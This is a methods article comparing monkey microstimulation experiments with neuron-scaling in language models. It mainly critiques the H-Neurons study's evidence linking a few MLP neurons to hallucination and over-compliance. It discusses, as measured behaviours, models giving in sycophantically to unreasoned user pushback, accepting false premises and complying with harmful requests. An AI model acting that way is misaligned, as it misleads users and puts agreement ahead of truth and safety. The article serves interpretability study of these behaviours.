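# How to interpret neuron-scaling experiments in language models: lessons from brain microstimulation

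## Stimulating neurons in a monkey and scaling neurons in a language model

In a neuron-scaling experiment, researchers choose a small number of a language model's internal units (its "neurons"), multiply their activity by a fixed factor while the model runs, and measure how its answers change. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this with neurons whose activity predicts false answers. Electrical microstimulation is an older neuroscience experiment with much the same design. A researcher passes a very small current through an electrode in the brain, which makes nearby neurons fire. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, stimulated the visual cortex of monkeys judging the direction of moving dots, which changed the monkeys' answers.

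Both experiments start from neurons whose activity correlates with a behaviour. Researchers change that activity and count how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. They intervene because a correlation doesn't show that the neurons contribute to the behaviour. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) points out that some neurons may carry information that later stages of the brain never use. Certain cells in visual cortex, for example, respond consistently to mismatched images in the two eyes, although the viewer sees no coherent depth. Recording alone cannot distinguish these cells from the ones perception depends on. It is also hard to tell how much a changed count shows about the neurons, a problem neuroscientists have had since 1990 to work on.

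### The monkey's task

Newsome and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to watch a circular patch of dots and report which way the dots were moving. Each dot lasts only a moment before another replaces it. If every replacement appears at a random place, the patch flickers with no overall direction. If every replacement appears at the same small distance and direction from the dot before it, the whole pattern drifts one way. Most trials mix the two, with a set percentage of the dots moving together and the rest appearing at random places. This percentage, called the motion strength, determines how hard the judgement is. At 50% the direction is easy to see, while at a few per cent a monkey does little better than guessing.

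A trial begins when the monkey fixes its gaze on a central point. The dots appear off to one side for one or two seconds. Then the dots and the central point vanish, and two small lights come on, one for each of two opposite directions, with no third light for "don't know". The monkey answers with a quick eye movement to one of the lights and gets a drink if it is correct. At zero motion strength there is no correct answer, so in *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making*, a later study with the same kind of task, the experimenters rewarded half of those trials at random.

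Researchers summarise the monkey's answers in a psychometric curve, which plots how often it chooses one direction against the strength of motion in that direction. Motion in the opposite direction counts as negative. Suppose a monkey answers "up" on 20% of trials when the motion strength is −10%, on 50% at zero and on 80% at +10%. These points lie on an S-shaped curve. Now suppose a disturbance makes the monkey answer "up" on 50% of trials at −10% and on 80% at zero. The curve has moved ten points to the left, so the disturbance has had the same effect on the monkey's choices as an extra 10% of the dots moving upwards. Newsome and colleagues expressed the effect of their current in this way, as the change in the dots' motion that would have changed the monkey's answers by the same amount.

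### Direction columns and pulses of current

The experimenters placed the electrode in area MT, a region of visual cortex where more than 90% of the neurons are direction-selective. Each of these neurons fires most for motion in one direction, its preferred direction, and much less for the opposite, or "null", direction. It also responds only to a limited part of the visual field. The experimenters therefore fitted the task to the neurons at the electrode tip. They placed the dots in the part of the visual field those neurons responded to and used the neurons' preferred and null directions as the two possible answers. The preferred direction could be upward at one site and leftward at the next.

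Neighbouring MT neurons mostly share a preferred direction. They form columns, and the preferred direction shifts in an orderly way between columns. Priebe, Pattadkal and Zemelman (2019), in *The Functional Organization of Area MT Neurons Revealed by 2-Photon*, imaged several hundred MT neurons in awake marmosets and found that the map of directions repeats about every 300 micrometres. The experiment depends on this layout because an electrode stimulates whichever neurons are near its tip. Newsome and colleagues used pulses of 10 microamperes, 200 a second, which earlier measurements suggested would directly activate neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip. They stimulated only where the preferred direction had stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. They ran the current for as long as the dots were visible on a randomly chosen half of the trials, so they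 could compare trials with and without stimulation in the same session.

The label "direction neurons" is a simplification, because most of these cells are also selective for binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images that gives a cue to depth. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) describes a map of disparity interwoven with the map of direction. Current delivered to a column reaches cells with both kinds of selectivity.

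A pulse has fairly complicated effects on an individual neuron. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, recorded from single neurons in the motor cortex of three macaques while delivering one pulse at a time. Neurons typically fired within 1.5 to 10 milliseconds of the pulse and then went quiet for 5 to 100 milliseconds. Much of the excitation was indirect, because the current activated nerve fibres near the electrode tip, which then excited other cells, some of them millimetres away. The chance that a pulse would make a neuron fire also depended on how active the neuron already was. These pulses were slow and in a different area, so the timings may not hold for 200 pulses a second in MT. Still, the results show that "current adds activity" is a simplification, though a useful one, since a pulse can make a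 neuron fire when it would otherwise have stayed quiet.

### The neurons of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. Researchers call this running internal state the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

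The neurons in scaling experiments are units of the MLP. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described the output of such a layer as a weighted sum:

y = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Here zⱼ is the activation of neuron j, a number that the layer computes from the current state, and wⱼ is the neuron's output vector, which stays fixed after training. Whenever neuron j is active, it moves the state along the same line, and the activation determines how far. The model that Geva and colleagues examined had 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers, and a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. The rest had an activation of zero because the model used ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero.

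Most current models have replaced ReLU with a gated design. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU, the most common version. A gated neuron computes two numbers from the state, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that this product can be negative. This matters for scaling because the same neuron may add its output vector to the state in one context and subtract it in another. Brain cells have no equivalent, because a firing rate cannot be negative.

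An MLP also has nothing like columns. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, would leave the model's computation unchanged, so a neuron's position is unrelated to what it does. Researchers have to pick neurons one by one, and a common tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activations. For example, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained probes to predict the answer to a sum from the residual stream at each layer, using roughly 9,000 to 10,000 solved problems for each model and problem format. They used the probes to find the layer from which the answer was present. If a probe's inputs are the activations of single neurons, its learned weights can also be used to rank the neurons. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but whether the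 model uses it is a separate question, as it was for the cells that respond to mismatched images.

### Counting answers

Two behaviours recur in the scaling literature. A hallucination is output that seems plausible but is false or unsupported by the evidence, such as a confident summary of a court case that never took place. Sycophancy is agreeing with or giving in to the user against the evidence. In a typical test of sycophancy, the model answers a question correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. To measure either behaviour, a person or program has to read free text and sort it into categories, which takes far more interpretation than scoring the monkey's eye movement.

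The count also depends on how the program chooses tokens. It can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). If the next token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, greedy decoding gives "yes" every time and sampling gives it about six times in ten. An intervention that lowers "yes" to 0.52 doesn't change the greedy answer but is detectable in a large enough set of samples. Lowering "yes" to 0.48 flips every greedy answer to "no", while sampling still gives "yes" about half the time.

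For this reason it helps to measure effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. If both answers have probability 0.5, the log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0; if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises 0.99 only to 0.996. The scale suits both kinds of experiment. Researchers usually fit the monkey's psychometric curve with a logistic function, which is a straight line in log-odds, so shifting the curve sideways adds a constant to the log-odds. In a language model, the log-odds of one token against another are the difference between their logits.

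### Adding and multiplying

Neuron scaling replaces the activation zⱼ of each chosen neuron with αzⱼ. A factor α below 1 suppresses the neuron and a factor above 1 amplifies it; at α = 0 the neuron contributes nothing. Scaling a neuron adds (α − 1)zⱼwⱼ to the state at the layer's output. Researchers often apply the same α to all the chosen neurons, although *CANS* (2026) proposes calculating a separate factor for each one.

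Steering differs from scaling in that the researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations, regardless of their current values. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) obtained the vector by running a model on prompts that elicit a behaviour and on prompts that do not, then subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Researchers use the term "steering" loosely, however, so the formula is a better guide than the name. For example, the "additive subspace steering" in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) adds a multiple of a component that the activations already contain, so its effect varies with the input, much as the effect of scaling does.

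The arithmetic for a single neuron makes the difference plain:

| Activation before | Multiplied by α = 3 | With 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| −2 | −6 | −1 |

The comparison between monkey and model is weakest in how the two interventions change activity, because current adds to it while scaling multiplies it. Current can therefore drive MT neurons even when the dots move in their null direction and the visual input barely excites them. Under scaling, a silent neuron stays silent at any α, unless scaling in an earlier layer changes its input. In a gated model few activations are exactly zero, but tripling a very small activation still leaves it small. Amplification also strengthens whatever effect the neuron already has in that context, so a neuron with a negative activation subtracts more of its vector.

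Steering a model is more like microstimulation than scaling is. *GAIN* (2026) identifies the brain's counterpart to scaling as gain modulation, in which a neuron's responses grow or shrink by a common factor while the stimuli it responds to stay the same. If tripling the activations of a set of neurons leaves an answer unchanged, the neurons may have no influence on that answer, or they may have been almost inactive on that prompt. Only the activations before scaling can distinguish these explanations, so researchers need to report them alongside α.

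## Stating what was scaled and claimed in the H-Neurons study

A neuron-scaling study is easier to judge if we write down separately how the researchers selected the neurons, what they did to them, what behaviour they measured and what they concluded. A name like "hallucination neurons" comes from how the researchers selected the neurons, but it sounds like a conclusion about what the neurons do.

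In the monkey experiment, the four entries fit together closely because the selection, the measure and the conclusion all concerned the direction of motion. Gao and colleagues selected their neurons using false answers to trivia questions, but measured the effect of scaling on over-compliance, their term for satisfying a request at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. How much the study shows about hallucination depends on how closely these two behaviours are related.

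### Selecting the neurons

The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from the model. They kept the question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, and they did not count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. This gave them 1,000 questions of each kind.

This filter removes questions that the model answers inconsistently, where a single wrong answer could be an accident of sampling. However, the questions a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure people and events than those it always gets right, so the activity of a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could also distinguish the two groups.

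Next, a second model, GPT-4o, marked the answer tokens in each response, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris". To measure how much each neuron was contributing at a given token, Gao and colleagues used a ratio called CETT, which they took from earlier work on sparse activation:

CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖y‖

Here zⱼwⱼ is neuron j's contribution to the layer's output y, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 4, its contribution has length 2. In a layer whose output has length 10, its CETT is 0.2. Activation alone would be a worse measure of a neuron's contribution, because a neuron with a high activation and a very short output vector hardly changes the model's state.

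The ratio ignores sign, so an activation of −0.5 also gives a CETT of 0.2. CETT therefore measures the size of a neuron's contribution at a token, but not its direction. It is only roughly a "share" of the layer's output, because contributions can cancel out, and the ratios in a layer may then add up to much more than 1.

For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. This gave two lists of numbers per response, or 4,000 lists in total. They labelled a list 1 if it came from the answer tokens of a hallucinated response and 0 in the other three cases. (The paper's equation reverses the labels for true and false answers, but the surrounding text and Gao and colleagues' released code both follow the scheme given here.) A neuron that is active during every answer, or throughout a response, does little to separate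 the lists labelled 1 from the rest, so the labels favour neurons that are active when the model is giving a false answer.

The last step was to train a probe on the lists. It was a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of the label 1 are a weighted sum of the CETT values x:

log-odds = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …

Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models in the study, has 348,160 neurons. With a weight for each neuron and only 4,000 lists, an unrestricted probe could fit its training data perfectly by coincidence. Gao and colleagues therefore used an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …) to the quantity that training minimises. A weight stays above or below zero only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty, and most weights end up at exactly zero. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, for which a higher CETT raises the probe's estimate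 of the probability that the answer is false.

The penalty yields a short list whether or not the information is concentrated in a few neurons. If two neurons rise and fall together, the probe can keep one and drop the other. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that 19 of the 22 neurons they selected were strongly correlated with others. Gao and colleagues note in the instructions published with their code that an ℓ2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing neurons, typically makes the detector 1–3% more accurate. Some of the information about hallucination therefore lies outside the H-Neurons.

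### Predicting false answers

To test the probes, Gao and colleagues sampled one response to each question and used only its answer tokens. Besides TriviaQA, they used NQ-Open (general questions from the web), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist (questions they wrote about invented things). One NonExist question asks who makes "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist, so any confident answer is a hallucination. As a baseline, they trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with H-Neurons, then with random neurons.

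| Model | H-Neurons per 1,000 neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
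| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On the three sets of real questions, the advantage ranged from about 7 to 20 percentage points. The probes were trained only on trivia questions, so their accuracy on biomedical questions is good evidence that the neurons track something broader than the quirks of TriviaQA. There are also very few H-Neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, they make up 0.10 per thousand neurons, or about 35 in total.

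Random neurons are a fairly weak baseline, though, because the researchers had picked the H-Neurons for their ability to predict. Even so, the random neurons often beat the 50% expected by chance, and a random set from Mistral-7B reached 80.9% on NonExist.

The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on the invented entities, where the H-Neurons scored 43.1%, below both the random neurons and chance. Gao and colleagues overlook this result when they write that H-Neurons outperformed random ones across all models and settings. The result matters because NonExist, the test with invented entities, is the detection test closest to over-compliance. The model has to decide whether to go along with a question that has no answer, and in Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that predicted false trivia answers did not predict that decision.

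### Scaling the neurons and measuring compliance

In the scaling experiments, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of every H-Neuron by the same factor α, between 0 and 3. They did not scale the neurons with negative weights. They had selected the H-Neurons for their activity on answer tokens, but their scaling formula is not restricted to those tokens. They argue that scaling changes each neuron's contribution almost in proportion to α.

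The H-Neurons study measured the effect with four tests and calculated a "compliance rate" for each. The test of false premises, FalseQA, includes questions such as one about a cat's feathers. GPT-4o judged whether the model complied, meaning that it answered without correcting the premise. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), which introduced FalseQA, describes 2,365 pairs of questions, each pairing a false-premise question with a true-premise one. The compliance rate covers only the false-premise questions.

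The misleading-context test uses part of a benchmark called FaithEval. The model reads a passage containing a fabricated claim, for example about Marie Curie, and then answers a multiple-choice question on it. Gao and colleagues count an answer that follows the passage as over-compliance, but FaithEval's own scoring counts it as correct. *HalluLens* (2025), a review of hallucination benchmarks, explains that FaithEval tests whether a model can stay consistent with the text it is given, even when that text is factually wrong. By that standard, a model that answers from its general knowledge instead fails. Whether following the passage is a fault depends on what the user wanted, so a higher score on this test is weaker evidence of a harmful tendency than a higher score on FalseQA.

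The pushback test is a standard sycophancy test with questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA. The user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the compliance rate is the proportion of cases in which the model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The fourth test measures how often the model complies with harmful requests.

All four rates measure only how often the model fails to resist, so they would rise whether its judgement got worse or it became more willing to go along with any prompt.

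### The size of the effect

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. Gao and colleagues report an average slope of about 3.03 for the three smaller models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and about 2.40 for the three larger ones (24 to 70 billion).

The H-Neurons study does not state the units of these slopes, but its graphs plot the compliance rate in per cent against α, which implies percentage points per unit of α. The rate cannot have been measured as a proportion between 0 and 1, because a slope of 3.03 would take it above 1 before α had risen by half a unit. The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, an independent replication on one of the models, reports slopes of a similar size, 2.09 percentage points per unit of α on FaithEval and 1.62 on FalseQA.

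In these units, a slope of 3.03 means a difference of about nine percentage points between removing the neurons (α = 0) and tripling their activations (α = 3). The unmodified model is at α = 1, so two-thirds of the range is amplification. Suppose an unmodified model accepts 60% of false premises. If acceptance rose in a straight line with this slope, the model would accept about 57% with the H-Neurons removed and about 66% with their activations tripled. The larger models' slope of 2.40 would give about 58% and 65%.

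Each average combines twelve curves, from three models on four tests, and some of them are not straight. On FalseQA and the harmful requests, compliance in certain models dipped at intermediate values of α. On the sycophancy test, Gemma-3-4B complied more at first and then less as α increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's internal state outside its usual range. An average slope poorly describes a curve that rises and then falls, so the individual curve is more informative about a particular model and test.

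The difference in slope between smaller and larger models is also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to this kind of disturbance, but they scaled a different proportion of neurons in each model, from 0.02 to 0.35 per thousand in the smaller models and from 0.01 to 0.18 per thousand in the larger ones. The same α therefore disturbed each model by a different amount, which could produce different slopes even if the models were equally robust.

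### What the design leaves open

The number of H-Neurons depends on λ, the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one with the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on new responses and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. They sensibly included the TriviaQA score to avoid picking neurons that the model needs for language in general, but they therefore chose the neurons partly by the result of an intervention. If suppressing the H-Neurons leaves trivia performance intact, this isn't independent evidence that the neurons are specific to hallucination, because the selection already favored sets that preserved performance. Newsome and colleagues, by contrast, chose their sites from recordings of the neurons before measuring how the current affected the monkey's choices.

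This is less of a problem for the compliance rates, which played no part in the choice of λ, although the sycophancy test draws on a source of questions that was also used in that choice. The choice of λ strongly affects which neurons are selected. In *Week 2*, a progress report from the Gemma replication, reducing the penalty to one-third of its strength raised the number of neurons with positive weights from 38 to 219 and the probe's accuracy by four percentage points. Both sets are under 0.1% of the model's neurons, so the claim of sparsity holds, but there is no single natural set of H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues do not report how their slopes would change with a different λ.

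More importantly, none of the four tests measures how often the scaled model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions. The study's strongest causal result therefore concerns over-compliance. Gao and colleagues connect this result to hallucination by proposing that a model that invents an answer is complying with an implicit expectation to provide one. This is plausible for questions the model could have declined. It fits less well when a model repeats something false it has learned, since there is no reason to expect a less compliant model to answer differently.

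Later results give some reason for caution about this link. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that setting the neurons to zero barely changed the hallucination rate itself. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadar (2026) found that medical hallucinations were easy to see in a model's activations but hard to correct by steering the associated neurons. Gao and colleagues themselves write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

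The study also lacks a control for the scaling. It compares H-Neurons with random neurons as predictors, but it reports no compliance curve for scaling random neurons, and the paper has no appendix that could contain one. Multiplying any few dozen activations by three might conceivably make a model more compliant, and the published curves cannot rule this out. The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* includes such a control on two of the tests, and the results favour the H-Neurons.

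### A ladder of claims

The table lists the conclusions that people draw from scaling experiments, from weakest to strongest. Each requires evidence beyond what the previous ones require.

| Claim | Evidence required | Evidence in the H-Neurons study |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** the neurons' activity predicts the behaviour | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline | Yes, for hallucination |
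| **Shift:** changing the neurons changes how often the behaviour occurs | Counts of the behaviour at several values of α | Yes, for over-compliance |
| **Specificity:** changing these neurons has more effect than changing others | The same scaling applied to control neurons | None |
| **Necessity:** the behaviour fails without the neurons | Loss of the behaviour when the neurons are removed | Only a modest average decline |
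| **Ordinary use:** the neurons produce the behaviour when nobody intervenes | A link from the neurons' natural activity to the behaviour | None beyond prediction |

Each rung of the ladder needs separate evidence for each behaviour. In the H-Neurons study, Gao and colleagues showed that the neurons' activity predicts hallucination and that scaling the neurons shifts over-compliance. They did not test whether the neurons' natural activity predicts which false premises a model will accept or which correct answers it will abandon. Their closest test was the detection test on invented entities, which worked in five models and failed in Llama-3.1-8B.

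Most of the paper's main claims are easy to classify. The claim that H-Neurons "reliably predict" hallucinations is a prediction claim, and the detection table supports it with one exception. The claim that the neurons are "causally linked" to over-compliance is a shift claim, which the curves support on average. Elsewhere, Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons "causally control" over-compliance, which many readers will take as a specificity claim, meaning that these neurons matter more than others.

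Gao and colleagues imply necessity when they say that their choice of λ ensures a set of neurons large enough to fully capture the signals driving hallucination. If so, removing the set should remove most of the behaviour, but they report no hallucination rates under removal. For over-compliance, the average slopes imply that removal lowers the rate by only two or three percentage points, so most of the behaviour remains unless it was rare to begin with.

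Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons emerge during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions. They applied their probes to the models as they were before instruction training, and the probes still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance. They also compared each neuron's weights before and after instruction training and found that the H-Neurons had mostly changed less than the average neuron. This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists early. But they did not scale neurons in the earlier models, so the result remains a prediction claim. Their description of these neurons as pre-existing "circuits" responsible for hallucination goes beyond that evidence.

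The paper's strongest claim is that H-Neurons encode a general disposition towards compliant answers, and that this explains why models put completing a task ahead of truth. This claim concerns ordinary use, so the scaling curves are indirect evidence for it at best, because most of the range they cover is above the neurons' normal activity. Supporting it would require showing that natural variation in the neurons' activity between prompts helps determine whether the model complies.

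## Plotting the effect against how close each decision was

The compliance rates in the H-Neurons study are averages over whole test sets, so they show the size of a change but not which answers changed. If compliance rises by six percentage points, scaling may have changed the answers to a few prompts on which the model was already undecided, made it slightly more likely to comply on every prompt, or reversed a handful of firm refusals. The last possibility is the most worrying, because it would mean that the neurons can outweigh everything else that influences the model's answer. In the monkey experiment, neuroscientists could distinguish these cases because they set the difficulty of each trial and plotted the effect of the current against it.

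### The effect of the current at 62 sites

Newsome and colleagues stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys, with 10-microampere pulses on a random half of the trials. They also shuffled the directions and strengths of the motion, so the monkeys could not predict the next trial. As Cicmil and Krug point out, the monkeys earned a drink only for reporting the true direction of the dots, even when the current pushed them toward a different answer.

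The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites: 18 of 38 in one monkey, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third. At 29 of these 30 sites, it made the monkey choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. This agreement is stronger evidence than the number of significant sites. With the 5% threshold that Newsome and colleagues used, chance alone would produce about three significant results in 62, each equally likely to go in either direction. If all 30 effects had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of 29 or more matching the preferred direction would have been about 1 in 35 million.

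At one example site from Newsome and colleagues, the current shifted the psychometric curve left by the equivalent of 7.7% more dots moving in the preferred direction, which added 43 choices of that direction over the session. At another, the shift was equivalent to 20.1% of the dots and added 118 choices. Later experiments found similar effects. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT made monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often and more quickly. DeAngelis and Newsome, who used twice the current, describe one site where the shift was equivalent to 38.7% of the dots.

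### Logistic curves and equivalent dots

To estimate these shifts, Newsome and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the choices at each site. In its simplest form, the regression is:

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S

Here x is the log-odds of choosing the preferred direction. C is the motion strength, which is negative for motion in the null direction, and S is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. The constant b₀ is the monkey's bias when there is no motion or current. Each extra percentage point of moving dots adds b₁ to the log-odds, and the current adds b₂.

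In this formula, the current adds the same amount, b₂, at every motion strength. Motion strength is measured here as a percentage of dots, so raising it by b₂/b₁ percentage points would have the same effect as the current. This ratio is therefore the size of the sideways shift in equivalent-stimulus units.

For example, a monkey whose "up" choices rise from 50% at zero motion strength to 80% at +10% has a slope b₁ of ln 4 / 10, or about 0.139. A shift worth 7.7% of the dots then adds 1.07 to the log-odds and raises "up" choices at zero motion from 50% to 74%. A shift worth 20.1% adds 2.79 and raises them to 94%. These are large effects for an electrode that directly activates only neurons less than a tenth of a millimetre away, and Newsome and colleagues write that the size surprised them.

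The conversion to dots depends on how sensitive the monkey is. A monkey with twice the slope needs half as many extra dots for the same change in log-odds, so the same electrical effect looks half as large in dots. Reporting both the shift and the slope avoids this ambiguity.

### Did the current affect only ambiguous trials?

Stimulation affects easier trials as well as ambiguous ones, in which the dots give the monkey little evidence of direction, although these experiments are often summarized as showing an effect only on ambiguous trials. At both example sites, the monkey chose the preferred direction more often with stimulation at every motion strength that Newsome and colleagues tested. Cicmil and Krug, whose review also covers the same laboratory's 1992 follow-up, describe a consistent shift of the whole psychometric curve, for easier stimuli as well as harder ones.

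The summary sounds right for two reasons. The first is that Newsome and colleagues chose motion strengths near the monkey's threshold, so that its unaided performance ran from close to chance to close to perfect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about very strong motion. The second is the shape of the curve, which the table illustrates by giving the effect of adding 1 to the log-odds at five starting points.

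| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −3.60 | 2.7% | +1.7 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.20 | 23% | +13 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 73% | +23 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 96% | +6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.60 | 99.6% | +0.6 |

The intervention is the same in every row, but its effect in percentage points is almost forty times as large at 50% as at 99%. An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so shifting it sideways changes the middle most. The smaller changes near the ends also take far more trials to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 73% requires about 65 trials with the current and 65 without it, while the rise from 99% to 99.6% requires about 2,700 of each. An experiment with a few dozen trials at each motion strength will usually find no significant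 effect on the easy trials, even if the current shifts the curve just as far there.

A measure without a ceiling avoids this problem. In *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, Nichols and Newsome (2002) let monkeys report any direction of motion instead of choosing between two. In a two-way choice, a monkey that already picks the preferred direction every time cannot pick it more often, but a reported angle can still shift by a few degrees. Nichols and Newsome found that stimulation influenced the monkeys' estimates even when paired with the most powerful motion stimuli available.

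Response times can serve the same purpose. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated the lateral intraparietal area, which may help form the decision, while monkeys judged moving dots and answered when they were ready. The effect on choices was most apparent when the motion was weak, as a constant shift predicts. The current also sped up choices towards the stimulated neurons' part of the visual field and slowed choices in the opposite direction.

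### One average from different sets of items

A language-model test set contains both easy and hard items, and the average effect of scaling depends heavily on the mix. Consider 100 prompts on which scaling adds 1 to the log-odds of complying. If the model is equally likely to comply or refuse on 26 of them and certain about the other 74, compliance rises by 23 points on the 26 and hardly at all on the rest, so the average rises by 6 points. If the model instead complies with every prompt 90% of the time, compliance rises to 96% on each, which is also an average rise of 6 points. The same average can therefore come from a large change on about a quarter of the prompts or a small change on all of them.

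Six points is also roughly the rise that the H-Neurons averages imply for the smaller models when α goes from 1 to 3. A third possibility is that scaling raises compliance from 1% to 99% on six prompts out of 100 and doesn't change the other 94, which would raise the average by 5.9 points. The log-odds on those six prompts would rise by 9.2, so these neurons would be far more powerful than neurons that add 1 to the log-odds on every prompt, even though the averages would be nearly identical.

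The starting compliance rate also affects comparisons between models. A shift of 1 in log-odds raises compliance by 23 percentage points in a model that complies half the time, but by 6 points in one that complies 90% of the time. A researcher comparing the two in percentage points would wrongly conclude that the first model was almost four times as sensitive to the intervention. For the same reason, a difference in average slope between small and large models, or between two tests, is hard to interpret without knowing how often each model complies before its neurons are scaled.

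For rare behaviours, by contrast, a small change in percentage points can be a large relative change. At a starting rate of 1%, adding 1 to the log-odds adds only 1.7 points but makes the behaviour 2.7 times as common. This could matter a great deal for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

### Constant shifts in steered models

Steering experiments provide some evidence that language models respond to interventions as the logistic formula describes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied both the evidence in the prompt and the strength of steering. For each of five personas, including psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions that asked a model whether it would say a particular statement. A prompt could include up to 128 earlier questions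 with answers that fitted the persona, and more examples made the model more likely to answer in the same way. The number of examples therefore corresponds to motion strength in the monkey's task.

Bigelow and colleagues built their steering vectors from contrasting sets of prompts, as Glass and colleagues did. They added each vector at various strengths and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the logits. A single formula described the results:

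log-odds of the persona's answer = b + γNᵏ + am

The constant b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. Steering contributes the same amount, am, however many examples the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as Bayesian evidence and steering as a change to the model's prior, the probability it assigns to the persona before any evidence.

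The formula can convert steering into an equivalent number of examples, just as Newsome and colleagues converted current into an equivalent change in the dots. With the made-up values b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples for the persona's answer to reach a probability of 50%, because √16 = 4 offsets b. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds, the examples need to add only 3, so 9 are enough. Without steering, 9 examples would bring the probability to only 27%.

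Adding a vector might have a constant effect if the model's later stages compute a concept's strength from the state's position along a fixed direction. Moving the state a set distance along that direction would then increase the computed strength by the same amount, wherever the state started. Bigelow and colleagues assume this kind of linear representation to derive their formula.

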